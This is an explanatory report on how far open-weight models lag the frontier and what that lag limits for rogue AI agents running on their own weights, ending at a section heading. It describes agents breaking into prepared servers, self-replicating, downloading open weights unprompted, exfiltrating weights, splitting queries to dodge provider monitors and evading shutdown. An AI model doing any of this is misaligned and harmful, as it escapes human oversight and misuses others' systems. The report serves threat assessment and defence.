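# How far open-weight models trail the frontier, and what that limits in rogue AI agents that run on their own weights

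## Why open models limit a rogue agent that steals nothing

The AI models behind chatbots and coding assistants are stored as very large files of numbers, called weights or parameters, which are learned during training. Anyone who has a model's weights and enough computing power can run it. An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private, so outsiders can use it only through an online service run by the developer or a partner, if at all. The frontier consists of the best closed models at a given date.

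The difference affects what an AI agent could do if no person or organisation controlled it, a question AI safety researchers have studied since at least 2023. An agent is a model joined to a program that lets it act, for example by running commands on a computer. An agent that nobody controls is called a rogue agent. If a rogue agent cannot steal a closed model's weights, and the companies that host models cut it off, it can only run on weights from public download sites. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about 3 to 10 months, according to estimates from 2026, so an agent that runs on them trails it too. This argument holds only under certain premises, some of which are much easier to check than others.

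### What a running copy consists of

A copy of an agent needs more than its weights to work on a new machine. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists the other requirements: an inference server, a harness, and the prompt that states the agent's task. The inference server is software that loads the weights onto graphics processors (GPUs) and answers queries with them. The harness, or scaffold, is the program that turns the model's text into actions.

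*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop that a harness runs. The harness sends the model a text containing the goal and the kinds of action available. The model writes its next action, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. The harness executes the action, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back. The record of what the agent has done is therefore in that text and in files on disk, while its skill at choosing the next action comes almost entirely from the weights.

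These parts differ greatly in size. The essay *Personality self-replicators*, published on the Alignment Forum in March 2026, looks at agents built on OpenClaw, a free agent framework. The files that distinguish one such agent from another total about 50 kilobytes of text. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up about a terabyte. On a slow home connection of 10 megabits per second, even a megabyte of text uploads in about a second, while the terabyte would take more than nine days.

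The copy also needs suitable hardware. Air and colleagues ran models of 27 and 35 billion parameters on a single A100, a data-centre GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model of 122 billion on two of the newer H100s.

### Rogue replication, step by step

In November 2024, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, introduced the rogue replication threat model, an account of how a harm could come about. Air and colleagues summarise it as a distinct class of threat in which autonomous agents acquire resources and evade shutdown. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, draws on METR to describe similar agents, which obtain computing power, copy their weights to new servers and adapt when people try to switch them off. An earlier METR report, by Kinniment and colleagues (2023), called the ability "autonomous replication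 and adaptation" and broke it into parts.

A rogue agent that runs on a closed model must first escape its developer's control, which is hard. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent inside an AI laboratory that uses compromised credentials to send copies of its own weights to an outside cloud. An agent that runs on an open-weight model doesn't need to escape, because somebody can download the model, start it as an agent and stop supervising it, on purpose or through carelessness. Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left escape out of their definition so that their threshold would still be informative after a leak or a theft. By the same reasoning, it applies to weights that a developer has given away.

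Once loose, the agent needs computing power, which it can buy with money earned through, for instance, freelance work or cybercrime. But when the *International AI Safety Report 2026* appeared in February, models could not reliably pass the identity checks required to open a cloud account. An agent can also take computing power without paying for it. In Air and colleagues' experiments, an agent broke into a server through a flaw in a web application and used the server's GPUs.

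The agent then installs its weights and harness on the new machine and starts a copy, which can do the same. Air and colleagues set off one such chain with a single prompt on a machine in Canada. It passed through machines in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, without human help. The researchers had prepared the targets themselves, each with one easily exploited flaw and no further defences, so the chain demonstrates the mechanics but doesn't show how an agent would fare against well-maintained networks.

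Large numbers also help the copies evade shutdown, since defenders have to find and disable every one. Estimates of how hard that would be are conjecture. *The Closing Window* cites a RAND report on the most drastic options, which include high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and an attempt to shut down the global internet. It doubts that even these would suffice, because some data centres have shielding. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) adds that selection would favour copies that hide better or earn more, so they would come to outnumber the others without anybody intending it.

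The evidence that AI systems can do all this is thin. Kinniment and colleagues built four agents on GPT-4 and Claude, tested them on twelve tasks, and judged them far from capable of replicating in the wild. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 more recent studies by how well each measures what it sets out to measure. Only two dealt with autonomous replication. Their findings conflict, and the reviewers rate the evidence "speculative". That rating applies to systems available up to mid-2025, before the release of any of the open-weight models that Air and colleagues tested.

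### Holding weights or renting a model

A rogue agent can run a model itself or use one that a provider hosts. A weight-holding agent runs its own copy on hardware it can use, so no provider can cut it off from the model. An API-dependent agent sends its queries through the provider's application programming interface (API), and the provider can revoke its access.

At first, the API-dependent agent faces fewer obstacles than a weight-holding agent. It can multiply by copying its 50 kilobytes of text to a cheap rented server, installing the harness and starting it. *Personality self-replicators* describes a harmless case in which an agent does this overnight with its owner's cloud credentials, and argues that current models can already do each technical step. RepliBench, a set of replication tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, includes the same case under the label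 "API only". The agent needs no GPUs of its own. It can also use a frontier model, a big advantage over a weight-holding agent.

An agent that buys access to a model always depends on other people's services. The hosting company can close its server, the model provider can refuse its queries, and payment firms can block its money. Bollinger and colleagues, who interviewed 14 specialists in security, open-source investigation and AI safety, consider the traffic to model providers the most reliable place to detect a rogue agent. They also note that customers can currently buy access under a pseudonym, and according to the essay an agent can switch providers or split its queries so that they look innocent. These tactics can delay a cutoff, but the agent still needs some provider to serve it.

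No API provider can cut off an agent that runs on its own weights. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) reports an experiment in which an agent copied its model's full parameters, and the copy could run on a local network with no outside connection. Such agents leave fewer traces for outsiders to find. According to *The Closing Window*, it may be impossible to stop people from running a released model that is small enough for an unmonitored cluster. A machine's owner can still shut down the agent running on it, but that stops only one copy, whereas an API-dependent agent stops everywhere at once when it loses its last provider.

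Bollinger and colleagues argue for monitoring cloud providers because, they claim, every reasoning step of a frontier-capable agent has to pass through a few of them. That is true only while nobody can download frontier-quality weights. An agent that accepts being some months behind the frontier can run on open weights and avoid those providers entirely. The lag therefore determines how much ability a rogue agent gives up by moving out of the providers' reach, and with no lag it would give up none.

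A rogue agent could also rent an open-weight model from one of the many companies that host them. It would find a replacement host more easily than a replacement for a closed model, but it would be no more capable than if it held the weights itself.

### The ceiling as a formula

The ceiling is the highest ability that a weight-holding agent can have at a given date without stealing weights. It can be written as an inequality:

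ability at date t ≤ F(t − L) + m − h

F(t) is the score of the best closed model at date t on some scale of ability. One such scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks. Another is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by the time a skilled human would need. The capability lag, L, is the number of months by which open-weight models trail closed models of equal ability. By definition, the best open-weight model at date t scores F(t − L), the score of the best closed model L months earlier. The capability gap is the same distance measured in points, the difference in score between the best closed and the best open-weight model on one date.

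The term m is the ability gained by modifying the downloaded model. Most of it comes from elicitation, which brings out more of a model's ability through better prompts, tools, harnesses or fine-tuning (further training on a modest amount of data). It also includes gains from distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs. The term h is the ability lost to limited hardware, for instance because the agent has to run a smaller model than the best one available.

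As an invented example, suppose the frontier rises by 1 point a month and L is 6 months, so the best open-weight model is 6 points below the frontier. If modification adds 2 points (m) and poor hardware removes 1 (h), the ceiling is 5 points below the frontier, and the agent is in effect 5 months behind. If the frontier rises steadily by g points a month, the effective lag is L − (m − h)/g, so a fixed improvement m makes up fewer months when the frontier moves quickly. Time horizons grow by doubling, so on that scale it makes more sense to count m and h in doublings than in minutes.

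F covers released closed models unless stated otherwise. Developers also have unreleased models. Counting them would raise F and lengthen L but not change the ceiling, which depends on what the agent can download. The choice of scale matters more. Open-weight models may trail by a different interval in hacking than in general knowledge, and each ability has its own L and so its own ceiling.

The inequality rests on four premises. One is that the agent steals no weights, which a single event could overturn. According to *Personality self-replicators*, theft is difficult for current models because the files are very large and some laboratories have begun to guard against it. However, Bollinger and colleagues cite tests in which models extracted weights from simple security set-ups. If a closed model's weights got out, the ceiling would jump to that model's level and probably stay there because,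 as *The Closing Window* points out, nobody can verify that every copy is gone.

The premise that the agent relies on no provider is closer to a definition, because it states which agents the formula describes. It excludes mixed cases, in which an agent could use an open model for reasoning that a provider's monitors would flag and send narrow technical subtasks to a closed model. *Persona self-replication experiment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests this division. The agent would exceed the ceiling on those subtasks for as long as it had access to the closed model.

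Another assumption is that a rogue agent does not train a frontier model from scratch. Researchers can test how plausible this is by estimating the computing power such training takes. The assumption looks safe for a single agent on a few stolen GPUs, but less safe for a very large population of agents. Kinniment and colleagues include training more advanced successors among the things that thousands or millions of copies might attempt.

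The remaining premise is that m is small. Like L and h, m can be measured directly, and it needs to be, because benchmark scores alone can mislead. Kinniment and colleagues warn that their results put no upper bound on the risk from a given model, since fine-tuning, a better harness or custom tools could turn the same weights into a more capable agent. If m were as large as the gap, the ceiling would be no lower than the frontier and the argument would fail.

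Even a sound ceiling on each agent's ability doesn't limit how many agents there are or how long they run. Kinniment and colleagues point out that crude methods such as ransomware or blackmail do serious harm when enough agents use them. According to *Personality self-replicators*, selection would make agents that spread and mutate better at surviving, but only within the limits of the underlying model.

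### When a closed-model agent moves onto an open model

The agent discussed so far runs on open weights from the start, so any copy it makes of itself has the same model and, apart from damage in transit, the same ability. An agent could also start on a closed model. It cannot take its weights along, but it can save its goals, instructions and records, which are only text, and give them to an open-weight model that it downloads.

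Air and colleagues tested something close to this. They gave agents running on Claude and GPT models the same task as the open-weight ones. Since these agents had no access to their own weights, they installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, on the server they had broken into. In some successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face, a public download site, although nobody had suggested it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working copy of Qwen in 81% of the runs in which it did not refuse. When Qwen had to attack the same target and copy itself, it succeeded in 19% of such runs. The harnesses differed, so the two figures are not a clean comparison, but they illustrate the kind of drop to expect when the installed model has to make the next copy with its own ability, however skilled the agent that installed it.

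Whether a character and its goals survive the change of model is a separate question. *Persona self-replication experiment* tested this with a persona from online communities that presents itself as an "awakened" AI. The experimenters fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o until it supported the persona well, and the persona then specified, with help from Claude Sonnet 4.5, what a successor should preserve. The experimenters used 50 training conversations based on these specifications to fine-tune a fresh GPT-4o and the open-weight Llama-3.3-70B. They then scored how strongly each model, without any prompt, preferred the persona to six other identities. The fresh GPT-4o's score rose from −1.08 to +1.38 after fine-tuning, while the Llama model's barely changed, from +0.25 to +0.42. When the Llama version was given the persona's prompt, the original told its own answers from the Llama version's in 26 of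 50 trials, no better than chance. This is weak evidence, because the samples are small, the persona itself was the judge, and LessWrong marked the post with an automated rejection. The tests also covered only style and stated identity, not whether the Llama version could do what a more capable model does.

That last point is why the ceiling applies to a migrating agent as well. Its files can give the new model its goals and a record of what has happened so far, but the skill to pursue those goals comes from the weights, and the agent can only use weights that anyone can download. While it still has access to the closed model, it can prepare by writing a better harness, drafting plans, finding software flaws or generating data to fine-tune its successor. Any resulting gain in the successor's ability counts toward m, so an agent that has had time with a frontier model may well have a larger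 m than one that began on open weights. Money, stolen passwords and servers under the agent's control are not part of its ability, so the formula doesn't limit them.

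## Measuring how far open models trail in general ability

Researchers have most often measured the lag in general ability, using a mix of tests in mathematics, science, coding and office work. Their estimates differ even for a single model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights in July 2024. According to TIME's November 2024 report on an Epoch AI study, the model matched the first version of GPT-4 about 16 months after GPT-4's release. The machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, puts it 71 days behind the frontier at its release. In October 2025, Epoch AI rated it on par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model of summer 2024, which implies no lag.

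All three figures can be right because they measure the lag differently. The 16-month figure is how long open models took to reach GPT-4's level of ability. The 71-day figure counts from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. The figure of zero comes from treating two scores as equal when they differ by no more than the margin of error. Anyone who computes a lag has to choose a scale, a rule for when two models count as equal, and which dates to subtract.

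### Putting models on one scale

A single benchmark can compare models only within a limited range of ability. As Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains, bad and terrible models both score 0%, while good and excellent ones both score 100%. The benchmark separates models only while they score somewhere in between, and at the present rate of progress that period is short. The research paper of the same name (2025) estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, on one numerical scale, so that two models can be compared even if they took different tests.

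The technique resembles one from educational testing, item response theory. In its common form, a model with ability θ, taking a test of difficulty b, has an expected score of

1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where a expresses how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fitting procedure looks for the abilities and difficulties that come closest to all the known scores at once.

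Epoch's index, ECI, is a scale of this kind. Its points mean nothing in isolation, but Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Scores shift between editions because new results change the fit. OpenAI's o3, for example, had about 144 points in the October 2025 edition and 147 in the May 2026 edition. Subtracting one score from another therefore makes sense only within the same edition.

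Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, publishes two scales that are easy to confuse. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of current tests, which the company replaces from time to time. Its Progress Index uses item response theory, and the company says it is meant to stay consistent over time so that people can compare models released years apart.

The choice of scale can change the measured lag by months, as it does for DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model released in December 2024. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses the Intelligence Index and matches DeepSeek V3 with Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* averages four benchmarks, with the best result of each era set to 100. On that scale, DeepSeek V3 (94.1) nearly matches GPT-4o (95.5), which was seven and a half months older. In the October 2025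 edition of ECI, DeepSeek V3 scored higher than any closed model released before OpenAI's first reasoning models appeared on 12 September 2024, which puts the lag at three and a half months.

Some of this spread is noise. yaroslavvb scores models from 2023 and 2024 on an index built from the hard tests of 2026. These models all score low, and yaroslavvb warns that their order is unreliable. The index ranked one small model, Solar Mini, above stronger open models of its time, so the count excludes it. *How far do open weights trail the frontier*, a short forum post, plotted the lag on ECI instead and got a curve that diverges from one based on the Artificial Analysis index.

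### Epoch's estimates, from a year to four months

The often-quoted one-year lag comes from the November 2024 study. Its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open model performed on par with closed models, "but with a lag of about one year". GPT-4 was unusually hard to surpass. According to Epoch AI, it topped ECI for roughly a year, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

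In October 2025, Epoch AI compared the best open and closed models' scores over time and measured how many months open models took to match closed ones at each level of ability. From January 2023 to October 2025, this lag averaged 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, which Epoch rounded to 3 in its headline. The gap in scores at a given time averaged 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. Epoch counted an open model as having caught up once its score was no longer significantly lower, so DeepSeek-V2, at 125 points, counted as having reached GPT-4, at 126, after about 14 months.

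Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best models by an average of four months from 1 January to 28 May. For each day in that period, it took the available open-weight model with the highest ECI score and found the most recent date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better than this open model. The time since that date was the day's lag.

Epoch AI tests whether one model is "significantly better" than another by randomly resampling its whole set of benchmark scores many times, so that some results appear more than once and others drop out, and refitting ECI each time. Each fit gives every model a slightly different score, and Epoch AI compares the two models within the same fit. If the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the fits, Epoch AI counts it as having caught up.

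This is a lenient test, since an open model can lose 19 out of 20 comparisons and still pass. The test is also easier for a weaker model to pass when there is less evidence about the two models, because their scores then vary more between fits. When Epoch AI required the open model's point estimate, its single best-guess score, to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag grew from four months to six.

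The gap in points averaged 8, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI compares this to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, so 8 points appear to represent much more than four months of progress. The lenient test explains part of the mismatch, because it shortens the measured lag but isn't used to calculate the gap in points.

The ceiling formula in the previous section assumes that the best open model scores what the frontier scored L months earlier, but this doesn't hold for a lag from the lenient test. On 28 January 2026, four months before the end of the period, closed models had reached at least 154.2 points (GPT-5.2 Pro). Kimi K2.6, the highest-scoring open model in the May table, has 151.6. Setting L to four months would therefore place the ceiling at least 2.6 points too high.

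The older ECI estimate puts the lag at three months and the newer one puts it at four. The two estimates cover different periods and use different procedures, and four months lies well inside the older estimate's interval, so the difference doesn't show that the lag grew.

### One model worked through

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. In the table Epoch AI published that May, Kimi scored 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, released on 7 August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.45, released on 18 November 2025). Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model to score higher than Kimi, had been out for 153 days when Kimi was released. GPT-5, a former record-holder that Kimi outscored, had been out for 256 days.

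The 153-day figure fits the definition of the capability lag because it counts from when the frontier passed Kimi's level. The 256-day figure counts from the release of a model that Kimi beats, and it may be too high. OpenAI released GPT-5 Pro on 7 October 2025. If its score lies between GPT-5's and Kimi's, it was the last record-holder that Kimi overtook, and the longer figure falls to 195 days.

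The lenient test could shorten the lag. Suppose, for illustration, that Kimi beat GPT-5.2 Pro in 5% of the fits but failed the test against the stronger closed models released on 5 February 2026. Its lag at release would then be 74 days instead of 153.

The example also depends on Kimi having been the best open model. DeepSeek released V4 Pro four days later, but Epoch AI lists no ECI score for it. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro shared the open-weight lead on that month's Intelligence Index with 54 points, while DeepSeek V4 Pro had 52. The order is different on the revised index of June. yaroslavvb includes only models that beat every earlier open model, and V4 Pro is among them, level with a closed model 2.2 months older. Kimi was at or near the top on the day of its release, but it may have lost the lead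 within the week.

The lag also grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. Kimi's lag was 153 days at release and, if no open model overtook it, had reached 191 days by 28 May. An average lag over all days, such as Epoch's, will therefore tend to be longer than an average over release dates, which could be calculated from yaroslavvb's chart.

### Timing each step on a benchmark

Another method uses one benchmark at a time instead of a composite index. It divides the benchmark's scale into steps, usually of 5 percentage points, and measures the time between the first closed model reaching each step and the first open model doing so. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, a 2025 analysis, applied this method to WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. Open models took more than a year to reach GPT-4's level. Eleven months after OpenAI released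 o1-preview, none had caught up with the advance it brought.

When applied to 17 benchmarks in 2026, the method yielded about 110 data points. In these data, open models trail by roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months on the eight private ones, whose questions are at least partly secret. Few benchmarks have results for every important model, so a crossing counts only if the two models recorded for it were plausibly the first to make it. Claude Opus 4.7 made most of these judgements, and people overruled some of them.

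The method gives longer lags partly because a strong new open model crosses several steps at once, including some that closed models crossed long before. Llama 3.1 405B was the first open model to reach the level of GPT-4, which had come out 16 months earlier, and of GPT-4o, which had come out 71 days earlier. An index-based count keeps only the shorter lag, while the step count can include both. Kimi K2.5, for instance, produced a lag of about ten months on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2, although the model itself was closer to the frontier than that. The average therefore measures how long open models had lacked the abilities that a new release brings, which is usually longer than how far that release trails the frontier.

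Every completed wait has a start date and an end date, and the lag can be assigned to either. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's open-weight R1 crossed several of the same steps 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025. A backward-looking lag assigns the 4.3 months to January 2025 and measures how far back one has to go to find closed models as good as the best open model of the day. A forward-looking lag assigns them to September 2024 and measures how long open models will take to match the closed models of the day.

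Nobody can yet measure the forward-looking lag for the newest closed models, because open models haven't matched them yet. Averaging only the completed waits would underestimate the lag, since the longest waits are the most likely to be unfinished. The backward-looking lag doesn't have this problem, and it limits what an agent that runs on its own weights can do today. Estimating when such agents will have the abilities of today's frontier models requires a forecast of the forward-looking lag.

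Whether the lag has grown or shrunk depends on the method. In the step counts, on both public and private benchmarks, the lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. yaroslavvb finds almost the reverse, with the lag peaking at nearly 10 months in December 2024 and then falling to between 2 and 3.5 months. The two counts differ in scale and in what they average, so it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is real.

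### Why private tests give a longer lag

A public test can overstate a model's ability, because the questions may have leaked into the training data or the developer may have kept adjusting the model until its scores on well-known benchmarks improved. Both are harder when the questions are secret. If this happens more with open models than with closed ones, public tests make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI gives this as one reason its own estimate of the lag may be too low.

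The difference between 4 to 6 months and 8 to 10 months doesn't cleanly measure the effect, because the two sets of benchmarks also test different things. The private ones include ARC-AGI's puzzles and FrontierMath's very hard mathematics, while the public ones include GSM8K and MMLU, older tests of school arithmetic and general knowledge. All three benchmarks in the "reasoning" category are private. Open models may be weaker at unfamiliar reasoning, whether or not the questions are public.

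Hosting errors can also make open models look further behind than they are. WeirdML, FrontierMath and METR's time horizons use third-party hosts to run open models, so that the test questions stay secret. These hosts sometimes serve a model with small, hard-to-detect faults that lower its score. An agent running its own correctly installed copy of the model would avoid these faults, so it could be somewhat more capable than the test results suggest.

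The lag of 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks is probably an overestimate, partly because of errors in measuring closed models. OpenAI has had access to FrontierMath material, and ARC-AGI's questions pass through the closed developers' services during testing. If either has raised closed models' scores, those models were credited with reaching a given score too early, which makes the lag look longer. Most benchmarks also test more closed models than open ones, which gives closed models more chances to reach a score threshold by luck.

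Some later results fall between the two ranges. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects its studies, puts open models about 7 months behind on a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, and 6 to 7 months behind on hacking. The lag could be longer on everyday work than on any benchmark, because large closed developers have more business customers and learn from how those customers use the models, but nobody has measured this.

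### Closed models that outsiders cannot test

All these counts begin when the public could first use a closed model, or when a tester first scored it. Developers have their models before then and don't release all of them. This is Epoch AI's other reason for suspecting that the true gap is larger, and Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

The size of the error depends on how long a model stays private. For o3, Epoch AI lists a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025. If the December version was already as good as the released one, any open model whose nearest match is o3 trails by 117 more days than a count from the release date shows. The correction matters when comparing rogue agents with what a laboratory could use against them, but it doesn't change how capable agents running on open weights can be.

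Missing scores for open models cause the opposite error, making the gap look too large. Epoch AI suspected this in October 2025, because recent open models such as gpt-oss-120b had no ECI score yet and probably improved on DeepSeek R1. In the May 2026 table, gpt-oss-120b scored slightly below R1's latest version, but Alibaba's Qwen3-235B from July 2025 scored more than 3 points above it. New scores can therefore shorten the estimated lag months later.

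### The count in December 2026

The most recent figure comes from Raschka, who uses the Progress Index. For each major open model, he counts back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. The day the weights became public is the right starting point for an agent that runs on its own weights, because it can't use the model before then.

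Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no open-weight model had scored higher, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

Raschka compares scores directly, with no allowance for error, so his estimate of three months should be compared with Epoch's strict estimate of six months, not its headline estimate of four. The lag may have shrunk since May, but much of the difference probably comes from using different scales and averaging differently over time. As early as 17 June 2026, yaroslavvb found that the best open model, GLM-5.2, was only 3.4 months behind on another index from the same company.

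A three-month lag can still mean a wide gap in ability, because the gap also depends on how fast the frontier rises. If the frontier rises steadily by g points a month, a model that lags by L months trails by g × L points. On 3 December the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

In Raschka's figures, closed models passed Ergo's 323 points on 9 June and Kimi's 337 on 1 September, a rise of 14 points in 84 days. The frontier then rose by up to 31 points in the next 93 days. A lag of about three months therefore meant a gap of up to twice as many points in December as in September.

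The size of the gap also depends on which tests make up the scale. In early 2025, Epoch AI compared o1 with Phi-4 on a set of graduate-level science questions and on hard mathematics problems. Phi-4 was then the best downloadable model on these tests, but o1 led it by 20 percentage points in science and 29 in mathematics. Tests that only the newest closed models can do widen the gap in points but don't necessarily lengthen the lag in time, because closed models from three months earlier may do as badly on them as today's open models.

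Artificial Analysis rebuilt its Intelligence Index in October 2026. Version 5.0 gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. According to the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the new version drops four older tests, adds new ones in coding and science, and uses only the hard subset of a new physics benchmark. A model's scores can vary widely across the four categories. Raschka's example is Mistral Large 4, which scores 40.6 in knowledge work, 13.0 in science and 26.0 overall.

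Point gaps from before such a revision cannot be compared with those from after it. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Claude Fable 5 at 64.9 in June 2026 and at 60 about a week later, on the next version of the index. Kimi K2.6 trailed the best closed model by 6 points in April, and in July Artificial Analysis (2026) put Kimi K3 within 3 points of Claude Fable 5, but neither figure can be used to predict the gap on version 5.0. A lag computed within one version is easier to interpret, because both models have taken the same tests.

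### Choosing an estimate

| Estimate | Period or date | What it counts | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, as reported by TIME | November 2024 | Time for open models to match earlier closed ones | About 12 months |
| Epoch AI, ECI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Distance between the two frontier lines | 3.5 months (1.1 to 5.3) |
| Epoch AI, ECI, lenient test | January to May 2026 | Daily average; winning 5% of comparisons is enough | 4 months |
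| Epoch AI, ECI, strict test | January to May 2026 | Daily average; the open model's score must be higher | 6 months |
| Step timing, nine public benchmarks | 2026 | Waits that new open models ended | 4 to 6 months |
| Step timing, eight private benchmarks | 2026 | Waits that new open models ended | 8 to 10 months |
| yaroslavvb, Intelligence Index | June 2026 | Lag of GLM-5.2 at release | 3.4 months |
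| Epoch AI, furniture assembly | September 2026 | Lag on one new test | About 7 months |
| Raschka, Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | Lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro on that day | 93 days (64 at release) |

To place the ceiling on a particular day, the lag should be measured from the release of the first closed model that matched the best downloadable one, comparing their scores directly. In December 2026, that lag is about three months on the Progress Index. The lenient figure of four months should not go into the formula, because the frontier four months earlier was already ahead of the best open model.

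Most of what a rogue agent has to do is unlike the tasks in public benchmarks. If a private test of the relevant ability exists, its result should replace the general figure. Otherwise, a lag of 6 to 10 months is a reasonable guess. Someone who wants a safe upper limit on what an agent could do should still use the shortest credible lag, three months, because assuming too long a lag would set that limit too low.

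## Measuring the lag in hacking and long autonomous tasks

Many general indexes include contest mathematics, which is of little use to a rogue agent. The agent needs to operate computers, perhaps break into some of them, and work for hours without anyone correcting its mistakes. An open-weight model can match the frontier in mathematics and still be far behind in these abilities.

GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights on 16 June 2026, is an example of how far the results can diverge. The scores below, in percent, compare it with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026. They come from the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US government.

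| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics contest (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 92.9 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 80.1 |
| Hacking puzzles (CTF Archive Diamond) | 39.3 | 65.6 |
| Building exploits for known flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 57.2 |

Both models score close to full marks in mathematics and science, so those tests can show little difference between them. On the other three tests, GLM-5.2 scores about a third to three fifths as high as Mythos Preview.

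A general index can also make an open model look weaker at hacking than it is. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability, but similar to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in hacking. Its lag was therefore about six months overall and four in hacking. In May, CAISI (2026) had put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, while British tests put it five months behind on short hacking tasks. Because the error can go either way, no fixed correction to the general lag will reliably give the lag in hacking.

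### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

The most detailed public measurement is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026. AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the two open-weight models it considered most likely to lead in hacking when they came out.

It gave them 70 narrow tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding a weakness in a program. AISI grades the tasks by the expertise typically needed to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 an apprentice with one to three years' experience, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. The score was the average success rate.

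At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the most capable closed models of four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Import AI (2026), the newsletter of Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, gives a more precise reading of AISI's chart than "comparable". It puts GLM-5.2 at 4.3 months behind and places DeepSeek V4-Pro between GPT-5, from August 2025, and the stronger Opus 4.5, from that November. DeepSeek's lag is still about five months when counted from the first closed model to score at least as high, unless another closed model passed its level between August and November.

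These lags are measured on the day of release. By 27 July, when Moonshot was due to publish the weights of the stronger Kimi K3, GLM-5.2's lag on the narrow tasks had grown from 4.3 to 5.7 months.

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model has to carry out an entire attack on its own. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The model starts with access to the network. In these tests, each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens.

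GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is just under seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when it was new. V4-Pro therefore trailed the frontier by at least seven months on this range. AISI found broadly the same on its other ranges.

Accumulated errors lower scores on long attacks, but they don't explain why the lag is longer there, because they affect older closed models in the same way. An agent that succeeds at each of 32 steps 98% of the time, and cannot retry, finishes the chain in 52% of runs. At 95% per step, it finishes in 19%. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks and kept pace with it on the range up to step 11, where it stalled. It may have lacked a skill that the next step required, or it may be worse at sustaining a plan over a long run. AISI points out that the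 runs alone don't show which.

It could also be chance. AISI has few ranges, so it treats them as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks. Still, Irregular, a security company, saw a similar pattern in its own tests. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* places the model's overall hacking ability near that of GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with lower reliability. On Irregular's suite of long, multistage scenarios, GLM-5.2 often completed an early stage but solved none of the scenarios.

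### How far to trust the British figures

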